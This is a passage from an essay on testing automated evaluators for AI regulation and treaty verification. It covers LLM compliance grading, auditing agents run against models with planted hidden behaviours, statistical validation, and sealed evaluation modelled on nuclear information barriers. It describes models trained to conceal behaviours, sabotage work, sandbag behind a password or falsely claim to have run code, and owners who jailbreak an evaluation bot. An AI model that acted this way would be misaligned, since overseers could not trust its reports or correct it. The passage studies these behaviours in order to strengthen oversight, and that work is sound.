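| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.73 | 0.59 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.63 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
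| o3-mini | 0.62 | 0.78 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. The models also ranked the excerpts in roughly the same order as the annotators, with rank correlations from 0.76 to 0.86. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

Gemini's 0.86 and the annotators' 0.651 do not show that Gemini outperformed the annotators, because the first figure measures agreement with a median, which smooths out individual differences, and the second measures agreement among individuals. A fairer test, on 60 excerpts, checked whether a model could replace one of three annotators without increasing the distance from the other two annotators' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two, and the other seven models for none.

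The most worrying common error was leniency. A prompt asking for harsh scores cut GPT-4o's average bias from 0.46 points to 0.13, but its average error rose from 0.56 to 0.64. It became stricter without getting better at telling good systems from bad ones. Access to the text of the law's articles mattered more, as GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.65 without it.

The models also shared errors. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.92, well above their agreement with the annotators. A regulator that ran both models would gain little from the second, and might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

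### What carries over to coverage

AIReg-Bench tests whether systems comply with the law, not whether the law covers them. All 120 excerpts describe high-risk systems, so a program that called everything high-risk would make no coverage errors on them. The benchmark therefore cannot show how often a language model would miss a covered system or wrongly flag an uncovered one. The researchers also instructed GPT-4.1 mini not to base violations on lies or missing details, but a company that wanted to avoid regulation might well omit the facts that would show its system is covered.

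The method applies to coverage decisions better than the scores do. A coverage benchmark could use the same design, with several lawyers reading each document and giving reasons, and it should report lenient and strict errors separately. Leniency in a coverage decision would mean too readily accepting a developer's claim that its product falls outside the law, and so missing systems that the law covers.

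Such a benchmark would need documents from both sides of the legal line, ideally in pairs that differ in one decisive fact. For example, one tool might schedule interviews, and an otherwise identical one might also rank the candidates. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which lists 641 AI systems with their risk classes, could supply examples. appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* classified 628 German start-ups using legal expertise, language models and manual checks. Labels that a language model helped to produce would be a poor test of other language models, so lawyers would have to reclassify those cases without seeing the original labels.

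### Twenty-four altered files

An evaluator also has to notice when its evidence is out of date or comes from the wrong place. Language models were surprisingly bad at this in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026), a study of AI agents that configure computer networks. Before the system accepts a job as finished, a language model reads a file of evidence from the network's devices and judges whether it shows that the job is done.

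The researchers started with six sound files and made four altered versions of each, every one with a different visible defect:

- a snapshot that was out of date
- output attributed to a command that was not on the approved list
- an observation that a later one contradicted
- a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device

Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged all 30 files three times each, without knowing which ones had defects. Both accepted every file every time, including the 24 altered ones. A simple rule-based checker rejected those 24 and accepted the 6 sound files.

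| Verifier | Altered files caught (sensitivity) | Sound files accepted (specificity) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each language model | 0 of 24 (0%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Rule-based checker | 24 of 24 (100%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |

Zhang and colleagues wrote the checker for exactly these four defects and note that it is not a general solution. Despite its perfect result, it might miss a fifth kind of defect every time. Six defect-free files are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A checker that wrongly rejected 30% of such files would still have about a 12% chance of accepting all six.

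The 0% result comes from only two language models, both small and fast, and from 24 altered files based on just six originals. Repeating the question three times did not help because the models were consistently wrong, so a regulator that tested only for consistency would have given both models perfect scores.

For deciding coverage, this suggests using ordinary software to find every defect that can be defined in advance. Software can check that the documentation describes the current version of the product and contains each quoted passage, and that the marketing material names the same uses. The language model can then assess questions of meaning, such as whether ranking candidates by "availability" amounts to filtering job applications. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from the language models in their system, and think a fair test would need unfamiliar evidence that is open to interpretation.

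### When experts disagree

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires knowing which systems the law covers. Suppose lawyers all agree on 60% of cases and split evenly on the other 40%. An evaluator that got every agreed case right would match a randomly chosen lawyer only 80% of the time, and nobody could tell how many of its verdicts on the disputed cases were wrong. A regulator could therefore check the 1% error limits in O'Keefe and Frazier's clause only on the cases where lawyers agree.

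Taking the median or majority view can hide a serious doubt. On one AIReg-Bench excerpt about credit scoring, the three annotators gave scores of 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that gave a 5 would be marked fully correct, although the trained annotator who gave the 1 thought the system very probably broke the law.

The regulator would do better to keep every expert's answer and measure the evaluator in two ways. On cases where the experts agree, it can count the evaluator's errors. On contested cases, it can check whether the evaluator's reported probability reflects the split. If three of five lawyers consider a system covered, an evaluator that reports a 60% chance of a lawyer saying so is more accurate than one that reports 99%. That probability may differ from the chance that a court would find the system covered, since all five lawyers could be wrong. Court rulings would eventually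 provide firmer answers, but they come slowly and mostly in cases that someone thought worth litigating.

The evaluator should also report disagreement to the official and explain its cause. If the disagreement depends on a missing fact, such as whether a recruiter ever sees the rejected candidates, the official can ask the developer. If it depends on the meaning of a legal term, the official needs legal advice or guidance from the Commission, because more documents won't help. Averaging the opinions into a single probability would make these two situations look the same.

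### The case for automation and its main weakness

Marino and colleagues cite estimates that assessing one system's compliance can take people two and a half days and cost €7,500. O'Keefe and Frazier, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, argue that AI progress will reduce such costs because AI systems will take over many compliance tasks. A clause like theirs would let legislators pass a law early with less risk of burdening companies too soon. The prospect of such a law would also give developers a reason to build automated compliance tools.

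They accept that some costs will remain, for example when a rule requires human testers or a fixed waiting period. They also suggest that companies that properly use an approved tool could face fewer inspections or be presumed to have obeyed the law. A company that misled the tool would lose this protection.

The main objection is that a language model can write a convincing legal argument for a wrong conclusion. In AIReg-Bench, o3-mini gave written reasons for all its scores, including the 65 that were more lenient than the annotators' median. The stated reasons may also differ from the ones that produced the verdict. Human experts have a similar problem, since the annotators who gave 1 and 5 to the same excerpt all wrote justifications. But an official can question a lawyer about an argument, and a lawyer's mistakes do not automatically recur in thousands of other files.

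The official should therefore be able to open the exact passage behind each step of the argument, as with the linked test answers in the summary for Model K. The official must still decide whether the conclusion follows, and the links don't protect against a developer that describes its product misleadingly. If the evaluator's approval also brings legal protection, developers will have more reason to write their documents to win that approval. A regulator could inspect a random sample of the systems that the evaluator clears and look at how customers use them.

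## Testing auditing agents on models whose hidden properties are known

Researchers can't count an evaluator's errors on cases where experts disagree about the right answer, so they make known-answer models, whose true status they know beforehand. They train a chosen property into one version of a model, keep another version without it, and check whether an evaluator can tell which is which.

Most published tests of this kind involve auditing agents, which are language models that investigate another model with little human help. The agents usually look for hidden behaviours such as flattery or sabotage, while a coverage rule is more likely to concern an ability or a use. Their success rates therefore do not measure how accurately they would decide coverage, but a regulator could copy the researchers' testing method.

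### Training a property into a model

For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 known behaviours. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another becomes sceptical when a user brings up specific AI legislation.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, so that it would otherwise behave normally. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing a fictional AI that behaves this way, after which it behaved like that AI.

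According to Sheshadri and colleagues, when asked, models trained on conversations revealed their hidden behaviours on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents did so on about 51%. The researchers therefore added a second round of training against such disclosure, in a weaker and a stronger version. The stronger version cut the rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and the two versions of this second round produced 56 models.

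A rule about dangerous abilities needs different test models, and a regulator would not want to create models that can design pathogens just to test an evaluator. The regulator could teach some models a harmless substitute skill, such as troubleshooting an invented laboratory procedure, and not teach it to others. It could also train a model to hide a skill it is known to have. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* did this with some of its five models, and a team that was not told which ones could not reliably identify them.

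The labels on models whose hidden properties are supposedly known also need checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of the AuditBench models built on a smaller base model, Qwen3-14B. Only 7 clearly showed the behaviour their documentation describes. If the other 6 did not have it at all, a perfect evaluator would appear to miss the behaviour in 46% of the models.

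A "clean" label can also be wrong. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes TrojAI, a US intelligence programme that tested software for detecting planted backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Some models that nobody had tampered with had learned shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit in much the same way. False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, often because detectors flagged models that simply performed their task poorly.

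### Anthropic's three auditing agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents from 2025, each with its own test. The investigator agent had to find the hidden goal of a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit biases in reward models (the programs that score a language model's answers during training) and to conceal that it was doing so. Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* describes an earlier blind contest in which three of four human teams investigating the same model found its hidden goal.

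| Agent | Task | What it could use | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator, one run | Find one model's hidden goal | Chat, a search of the training data, tools for inspecting the model's internals | 13% |
| Investigator, many runs combined | The same | The same, plus a further agent that pooled the findings | 42% |
| Evaluation agent | Build a test for a named behaviour that separates models with it from models without | Designing, coding and running its own tests | 88% of runs |
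| Red-teaming agent | Find concerning behaviours without being told what to look for | Hundreds of parallel conversations | 7 of 10 behaviours |

Single runs of the investigator often failed because the agent fixated on an early guess. Combining runs helps. Four independent runs, each with a 13% success rate, would include at least one right answer about 43% of the time, but that answer would still have to be identified among the wrong ones.

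The evaluation agent's task is the closest to a coverage decision, because a regulator also knows which property to look for, since the rule names it. The investigator had the much harder task of guessing what was wrong with the model before it could look for evidence. The evaluation agent failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours, so more runs on the same models would add little information about how it would do on a new one.

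The red-teaming agent found its 7 behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person had to read. Anthropic acknowledges it developed the investigator on the same hidden-goal model it used for the final test, so the 13% and 42% may be too high for other models.

### AuditBench results and the missing false alarms

Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model. It questioned each of the 56 models in 16 separate runs and ended each run with ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten guesses to be right.

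The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Success rose to 58.0% with its best extra tool, which used a second language model to write many opening fragments of text for the target to continue. Tools for inspecting the target's internals helped less. When one of them pushed the target's internal activity towards "honesty", the target admitted to faults it didn't have, and success fell to 22.3%.

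How the researchers had trained the model mattered about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, but in only 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training. On this hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A regulator that tested its evaluator only on the easiest group would badly overestimate how well it works.

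These figures measure only sensitivity. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. It would also make ten guesses about a model with no planted behaviour, and all of them would be wrong. A test of whether an evaluator can decide if a regulation covers a model would have to include models it doesn't cover and require one verdict on each.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tests agents that check whether a customer has fine-tuned a model for harmful purposes, and it gives one of the few published false-alarm rates. The agent caught 50% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In the earlier example of 500 models, 20 of them covered, an evaluator with these rates would find 10 covered models and raise about 5 false alarms, so about two flags in three would be right. It would miss the other 10 covered models,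 which are about 2.1% of the 485 models it passed. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for review is a probability of just under 2%, so officials would have to review every model, including those the evaluator passed.

### Five models and a human auditor

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a human auditor working with an automated agent. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and used two benign versions for comparison. The agent held about 2,100 conversations with each model. The human auditor, who did not know which versions were benign, then had two hours to study the results.

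The auditor classified all five models correctly. The agent almost always flagged sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but its scores and summary report exposed only one of the three models that sabotaged. This evidence was lost when the agent averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. For example, if 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, which looks like noise. The auditor found most of the evidence by opening the conversations with the highest scores, so an evaluator's readable summary should link to those as well as report averages.

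The benign models made this a better test because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, in scattered and erratic ways. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the benign models had behaved as well as the released ones, an auditor could have identified all three saboteurs from the misalignment scores alone. When an evaluator is tested on models whose status is known, the models the rule doesn't cover should therefore resemble the covered ones in everything except the property the rule is about.

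However, five models is a very small sample. Coin flips would get all five right one time in 32. The saboteurs also did not try to hide.

### How many test models does a regulator need?

Suppose an evaluator flags all 20 covered models in a test. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is q, the chance of flagging all n models is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

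q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Covered models tested, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of models. The top row applies to Treutlein and colleagues' three saboteurs, so their human auditor could still miss most such models despite a perfect result.

O'Keefe and Frazier's clause would limit an evaluator's rates of misses and false alarms to 1% each. Showing that an evaluator meets these limits takes 299 covered models with no misses and 299 uncovered models with no false alarms. At the clause's maximum price of $10,000 a model, running the evaluator on all 598 would cost about $6 million, not including the cost of making the models. A given rule may cover fewer than 299 real models, so most of those tested would have to be artificial.

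A test that allows no misses can also fail good evaluators. An evaluator with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail 78% of the time. A larger test can allow a few misses, since one miss in 473 models or two in 628 supports the same conclusion.

The TrojAI programme shows that it is possible to make this many small models. Its test team made 19,264, about half of them with backdoors. Training a simple image classifier took 5 to 10 hours on one A100 chip, so training 598 would take about 3,000 to 6,000 chip-hours. Large language models would take far more, although a regulator could reduce the chip-hours needed by fine-tuning existing models.

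### Why related models count for less

The calculation assumes that each test model is an independent case. Models that share a base and a training recipe often share weaknesses too, and an evaluator that catches one will probably catch its siblings. Survey statisticians adjust for this with a formula for the effective sample size,

effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of models in each family and r is the correlation between an evaluator's results on two members of the same family. If r is 0, every model counts in full. If r is 1, each family counts as a single model.

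Suppose a regulator tests 300 covered models from 15 families of 20, and r is 0.5. The effective number of models is 300 / 10.5, or about 29. With no misses, the highest plausible miss rate is then about 10%, compared with 1% for 300 independent models. Spreading the 300 models over 150 families of two would raise the effective number to 200. Testing new families is therefore better than testing more members of the old ones.

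The regulator must also take r from other tests or guess it cautiously, because a test with no misses contains no information about whether misses come in clusters. AuditBench's 56 main models all have the same base, so more runs on them cannot show how much the agent's success varies from one base to another. The 16 runs on each model improve the estimate for that model only.

### When the grader makes mistakes

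Automated evaluators often use a language model to grade answers, and its mistakes can change the verdict. Suppose a rule covers any model that answers at least 28% of a set of questions correctly, and the grader accepts 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 90% of wrong ones (its specificity). If a model answers 25 of 100 questions correctly, the grader accepts, on average, 22.5 of the 25 correct answers and 7.5 of the 75 wrong ones. The model therefore appears to score 30%, and the rule appears to cover it.

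The following formula reverses the error:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the correction gives (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.80 = 25%, which moves the model back below the 28% threshold. If that threshold came from a reference model's score under the same grader, the regulator would have to correct it as well.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the grader's error rates, which someone has to measure by marking a sample of answers by hand. A specificity estimate of 90% from 100 hand-marked wrong answers has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the true specificity is 94%, the corrected score is 28.6% and the rule covers the model. Any true specificity above 93.3% would reverse the verdict, and the chance of that is roughly one in eight. For a model this close to the threshold, marking all its answers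 by hand would be safer than relying on the formula.

The formula also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for every model. A grader that favors long, confident answers will have a lower specificity on a model that writes them, so the hand-marked sample should include answers from the model under review. A negative result suggests that the error rates are wrong. With the same grader, for example, an observed score of 8% would give an estimated true rate of −2.5%.

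*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports that its automated behavioural tests correlate strongly with judgments made by hand. This is encouraging, but a correlation cannot replace the two error rates, because a grader that added ten points to every model's score would correlate perfectly with the true scores and still put some models on the wrong side of a threshold.

Some mistakes can't be seen from a detector's labels alone. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examines detectors that label what an AI agent did, such as whether it verified a result from a software tool. On chemistry tasks, models often silently corrected a faulty tool when they could do the calculation themselves, and relied on its output almost completely when they couldn't. A detector that looked only for a repeated calculation would miss both behaviors. The paper recommends keeping the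 tool's original output, the value the model then used and the detector's label visible, which would let a reviewer catch such an error.

### A validation plan

A regulator applying these lessons could start with hidden test models from several makers. If one laboratory made them all, an evaluator could learn that laboratory's habits. The makers should use different base models and training recipes, and independent testers should confirm that each model has the property it is labeled as having.

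TrojAI offers a way to keep the test models secret. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, and NIST ran them on its own offline machines. The teams received results but never saw the test models. NIST also limited how often they could submit, which makes it harder to pass by luck. An evaluator with a true miss rate of 2% has about a 0.2% chance of flagging all 299 covered models. If its developer could submit 100 different versions, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 21%.

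The test set also needs borderline cases. The makers could give copies of one base model increasing amounts of training in the stand-in skill, measure each copy's ability with a long and expensive test, and choose several on either side of the threshold. The regulator should report errors on these cases separately, because otherwise a developer could improve its overall error rate just by asking for easier cases. An evaluator that misjudges 0.5% of clear cases and 20% of borderline ones has an overall error rate of about 2.5% if a tenth of the cases are borderline, and about 10% if half are.

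The next step is to give the same models to blind panels of experts. Some panels would work alone and others with the evaluator's output, which would show whether the evaluator helps experts, can replace them or misleads them. The regulator can score both the evaluator and the panels when a model's hidden properties are known, but on real models it can only measure how far they agree, and experts often disagree with each other.

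A trial period without legal effect would then show how the evaluator handles real models and paperwork. Officials would make every decision in the usual way and compare it with the evaluator's verdict afterwards. This would reveal false alarms quickly, because officials can look into every flag, but misses are much harder to find. If the evaluator clears 457 models and one of them is covered, a full investigation of 50 chosen at random has only an 11% chance of including it. The regulator should therefore do extra checks on cleared models near the threshold, and on some chosen at random in case the evaluator is confidently wrong.

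The evaluator needs retesting whenever its own language model changes or developers start building models in a new way. Rerunning the old test set shows whether an update has broken something, but checking whether the evaluator works on a new architecture or training method requires new test models.

### Who decides how many errors are acceptable?

The NIST guidance on benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy also applies to testing an evaluator. The evaluator's error rate on 598 particular models is different from its expected error rate on the wider population of models, which is the rate that matters for the law. This distinction helps a regulator state what it has measured, but it doesn't settle how low the error rate has to be.

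In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) complain that neither the EU's AI Act nor NIST's risk management framework sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Aviation, by contrast, limits failures of a critical function such as flight control to one per billion operating hours. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure for an AI system and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical tool would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass only if the bound was below that probability.

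The tool takes a sample input, such as a photograph of a road, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records how much confidence the system gives to the most likely wrong answer. It fits a bell curve to these numbers and uses the curve's tail to estimate how often a wrong answer would win. After repeating this for many inputs, it averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which for an upper bound at 95% confidence gives

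margin = √(ln 20 / (2n)),

so a margin of one percentage point takes about 15,000 inputs.

The tool's estimates were within 1% of the exact answer on networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough to calculate exactly. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the numbers don't always follow a bell curve, for example when language models read text with random typing errors. The tool covers only accidental failures, not attacks, so it can't test whether developers can trick an evaluator.

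The tool measures one system's failures over many inputs, whereas a regulator validating an evaluator needs to measure the evaluator's failures over many models. Building 15,000 test models takes far more work than altering photographs, so the zero-miss calculation is more practical for that purpose. The order of the steps is the more useful part of the proposal, because an authority that publishes the limit before anyone runs the test cannot adjust it afterwards to suit the evaluator it has already paid for.

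### Does success on known models carry over to new ones?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that tests cannot assure regulators about AI as they do about cars. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, physics explains why it will also do so at lower speeds. Nothing comparable lets regulators predict a neural network's answers to new requests from its answers on a test. In their example, a chatbot in a toy refuses every dangerous request on a test because those requests all happen to contain the word "help". It would still answer a request for bomb instructions that didn't contain the word.

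Their argument is about new inputs to one model, but it also applies to new models examined by one evaluator. An evaluator might pass every test by recognising the traces of artificial training instead of the property itself. Sheshadri and colleagues raise a similar worry about AuditBench, because narrow fine-tuning changes a model in small, recognisable ways, while a behaviour that emerges by itself may be more diffuse. In TrojAI, methods that worked on image classifiers often failed on language models. In one round, the analysts had results for about 300 models out of some 900 million possible combinations of settings.

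The best reply is that a statistical guarantee doesn't require a theory of why something works. If the test models are a random sample of the models that the evaluator will face, the 299-model calculation holds whatever goes on inside them. Stanovsky and colleagues concede that approved drugs have side effects that nobody can explain. Perl, one of their co-authors, also co-wrote the proposal for a statistical bound. That proposal is consistent with the objection because the bound applies only within a stated range of inputs.

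Some evidence also suggests that methods can carry over from planted properties to natural ones. Kane and colleagues train a small share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a behaviour, because a model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster. This method distinguished five models with planted behaviours from matched controls, which ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to do. They then tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, though nobody is known to have planted this behaviour. Training 5% of the weights brought out 64% as much of the behaviour as training all of them did, compared with 0% for two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model. But they tested only a handful of natural cases and did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

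The reply fails when future models differ from those in the sample. Next year's models will not be a random draw from this year's, and some developers will build theirs with the evaluator in mind. Stanovsky and colleagues would require human oversight for high-risk uses, but a human expert judging an unfamiliar kind of model is also extrapolating from familiar ones. A regulator could limit the problem by approving an evaluator only for the kinds of model in its test set and for a fixed period, perhaps a year. Any other kind of model would go straight to a human reviewer, and the evaluator's maker would have to pay for new test models before the approval could cover it.

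## Sealed evaluators for treaties between states that distrust each other

A national regulator can order a company to submit its model for testing, but a state has no such power over a rival. Suppose two states agree to restrict any model that can help someone design a pathogen, and one of them wants to know whether the agreement covers the other's newest model. The model's owner won't hand over the weights, because its rival could copy them. The inspector won't hand over its test, because the owner could train the model to fail it and because the questions might contain dangerous information. They need an evaluator that keeps each side's secrets from the other and releases only the result.

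Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem since the 1990s. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries on verifying that states have dismantled their warheads, distinguishes trust from confidence. Two states may trust each other very little and still be confident that they would detect cheating.

### Measuring a warhead without seeing the data

The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, brought together the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to find ways of inspecting plutonium from weapons. Standard radiation detectors were accurate enough, but their readings would have revealed classified information. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the solution. The parties provisionally agreed on an instrument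 that would check three properties:

- whether plutonium is present
- whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1
- whether the mass of plutonium is above an agreed threshold, which the parties had not yet set in 2001

The instrument measures these properties, compares them with the thresholds and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. The thresholds can be public even though the measurements are secret.

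An information barrier is the equipment and procedures that keep the measurements inside the system. In the Trilateral design, shielded cabinets block electromagnetic signals. The software sits on chips that nobody can rewrite, and the secret data stay in memory that empties when the power goes off. The operator has a few switches and no keyboard. A separate "security watchdog" cuts the power if anyone tries to open the system during a secret measurement.

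Other systems compare an item with stored measurements of a reference item, much as the proposed EU benchmark score compares a model with a reference model. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, by Glaser, Barak and colleagues, discusses one that confirms the identity of a plutonium component from 16 numbers. Such a system needs little data, but the states have to store the reference measurements and keep them secret.

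### How each side checked the device

Both parties have to trust the same device, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*. The host, whose warheads are under inspection, worries that the device will leak secret information about them, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a green light whatever is inside the container.

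The Trilateral design had an open mode, in which the inspector could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the raw data, and a secure mode, which gave only a yes or no. The measuring equipment received no signal showing which mode was in use, so it should have worked the same way in both. When an American team demonstrated a prototype to Russian visitors in 2000, it measured two unclassified samples in open mode and then a real weapon component in secure mode. The team then remeasured one of the unclassified samples, chosen by the Russians, in secure mode.

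This is a known-answer test, and it has the same weakness as testing auditing agents on artificial models. The unclassified samples may be quite unlike the warheads, so a device could judge every sample correctly and still be wrong about the warheads. Langner and colleagues also discuss an electronic simulator that feeds artificial detector signals into the system, which would let inspectors test many more cases without relying on the host's materials.

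Britain and Norway went further and designed their device together, starting in 2007. They built it from standard commercial parts and wrote two versions of the software that perform the same analysis, to learn which one they could check more easily. One is in a high-level language, which is easier to read but needs a compiler to turn it into machine code. The other is in assembly code, which is much closer to the instructions that the chip carries out. States that build an AI evaluator together will find it much harder to check, because nobody can read a language model's weights line by line.

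### What the trials found

In 2012, the British and Norwegian team tested its device on plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, present. The team then improved the analysis and, in 2014, tested the device again on internationally recognised standard samples to estimate its false positives and false negatives in a laboratory. The 2015 paper does not give figures for these. Norway and the United Kingdom describe the device as a research tool and regard interpreting its results on unknown items as the harder problem.

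Suppose the device wrongly rejects 1% of genuine warheads, and a host presents 1,000 containers, one of which is a fake. The device will show about 10 red lights for genuine warheads and at most one for the fake. A red light is then much more likely to come from an error than from the fake, and the inspector has no data to tell them apart.

Later work has made the devices easier to build. *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* describes a barrier built around a commercial neutron counter for an American and British exercise in 2011. The two countries tested the barrier extensively in 2013 and 2014. In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) tried the British and Norwegian method on used reactor fuel and found that its results agreed well with those of a second method, with some discrepancies.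 Padilla, Siefert and colleagues developed a way to add barriers to commercial equipment, but they still consider the main difficulty to be making a barrier that inspectors can authenticate and that does not leak information.

### When the device fails and nobody can see why

The two American prototypes of the Trilateral system had intermittent faults that occurred in secure mode but not in open mode. The engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes because they could see diagnostic information only in open mode, and an inspector in the field would have had even less information.

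The inspector could switch to open mode and measure an unclassified sample, but this would not reveal a fault that occurs only in secure mode. Measuring the same warhead again helps if the first failure was random. In the example with 1,000 containers, 10 genuine warheads would be expected to fail the first measurement, but only 0.1 would be expected to fail a second independent measurement as well. But a thick container that caused the first failure will probably cause the next one too.

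Langner and colleagues suggest a third option, a private display that shows error codes only to the host. The host could then repair the device without revealing anything, and a one-way connection would assure the inspector that the host was not tampering with it. But the inspector would still have to take the host's word for which code appeared. The two sides might do better to agree on a short list of harmless codes, such as "detector too cold" or "background radiation too high", that both can see.

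### What a sealed AI test has to establish

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) set three requirements for testing another state's model. The test must be authentic, meaning it runs on the right model; secure, meaning neither side learns the other's secrets; and effective, meaning it measures what the states care about. They consider the first two narrow technical problems and the third a long-term scientific one.

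An inspector can check that the model being tested is the one in use by comparing hashes of their weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and two different files almost never have the same hash. Nuclear inspectors have no equally simple way to show that an object presented for inspection really is a warhead.

A matching hash shows that the tested weights are the ones in use, but not that the test showed the model's full abilities. A state could train a model to do badly on biology unless the prompt contains a secret password. The hash would match and the agreed test would run correctly, but the evaluator would still clear a dangerous model. Scher and Thiergart want researchers to develop ways to prove that a model is not underperforming like this, but warn that such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

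The state could also have a second model that it never declares. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore treat testing declared models as one of several tasks, including accounting for how known data centres use their chips and checking for hidden data centres. They also point out that confirming a model's score on a risk test does not show that the test, or the limit, addresses the danger that led to the treaty.

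### A jointly built Evaluations Bot

A fixed set of questions is the easiest test to seal, because both states can approve the code in advance and know what it will do. But Scher and Thiergart argue that an effective evaluation may require repeating experiments, changing the prompting strategy and training the model further. A human inspector with enough access could do all of this, but would also learn a great deal about the model and could report it to their own government.

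One proposed alternative to a human inspector is an "Evaluations Bot", an AI system that the two states design together. It would run in a data centre that both trust, attack the model in different ways, follow up on any weaknesses it found and release only a final result. The states could then erase the bot, which they could not do with an inspector's memory. Designing it together could also give both states some assurance that it was competent and had no hidden mechanism for leaking secrets.

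The bot may not be accurate enough, since today's auditing agents miss many hidden behaviours. It also has to resist manipulation by the model it is testing. An owner could train its model to produce text that makes the bot stop early or report a low score, and Scher and Thiergart say that models need to become more robust to such "jailbreaks" for this kind of work.

If the two states design the bot jointly and both have a copy, either can practise against it until its own model passes. The inspecting state could reduce this risk by adding secret instructions just before the test, but the owner could not check them. A strict limit on the bot's output would protect the owner even from hostile instructions, because the bot could send out very little of what it learned.

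The bot's result would show that the agreed auditor examined the agreed model and reached the reported verdict. Before either state submitted a secret model, the two states could test the bot together on models whose correct verdicts they already know, to measure how often it is right. All the data would be visible during these tests, as it was in the nuclear engineers' open-mode tests.

### Running the test in protected hardware

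A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to test a model when its provider and the auditor don't trust each other:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the test data.
2. The protected environment starts up with published software and issues an attestation, a signed record of exactly what it is running.
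3. The provider sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test, both encrypted so that only the protected environment can open them.
4. The test runs and produces a single overall result. A second attestation links that result to the hashes of the model, the code and the data, and goes into a public log.

People who use the model later can check that it is the one in the log. The attestation is good evidence that this test gave this score on this model, but not that the test was a good one.

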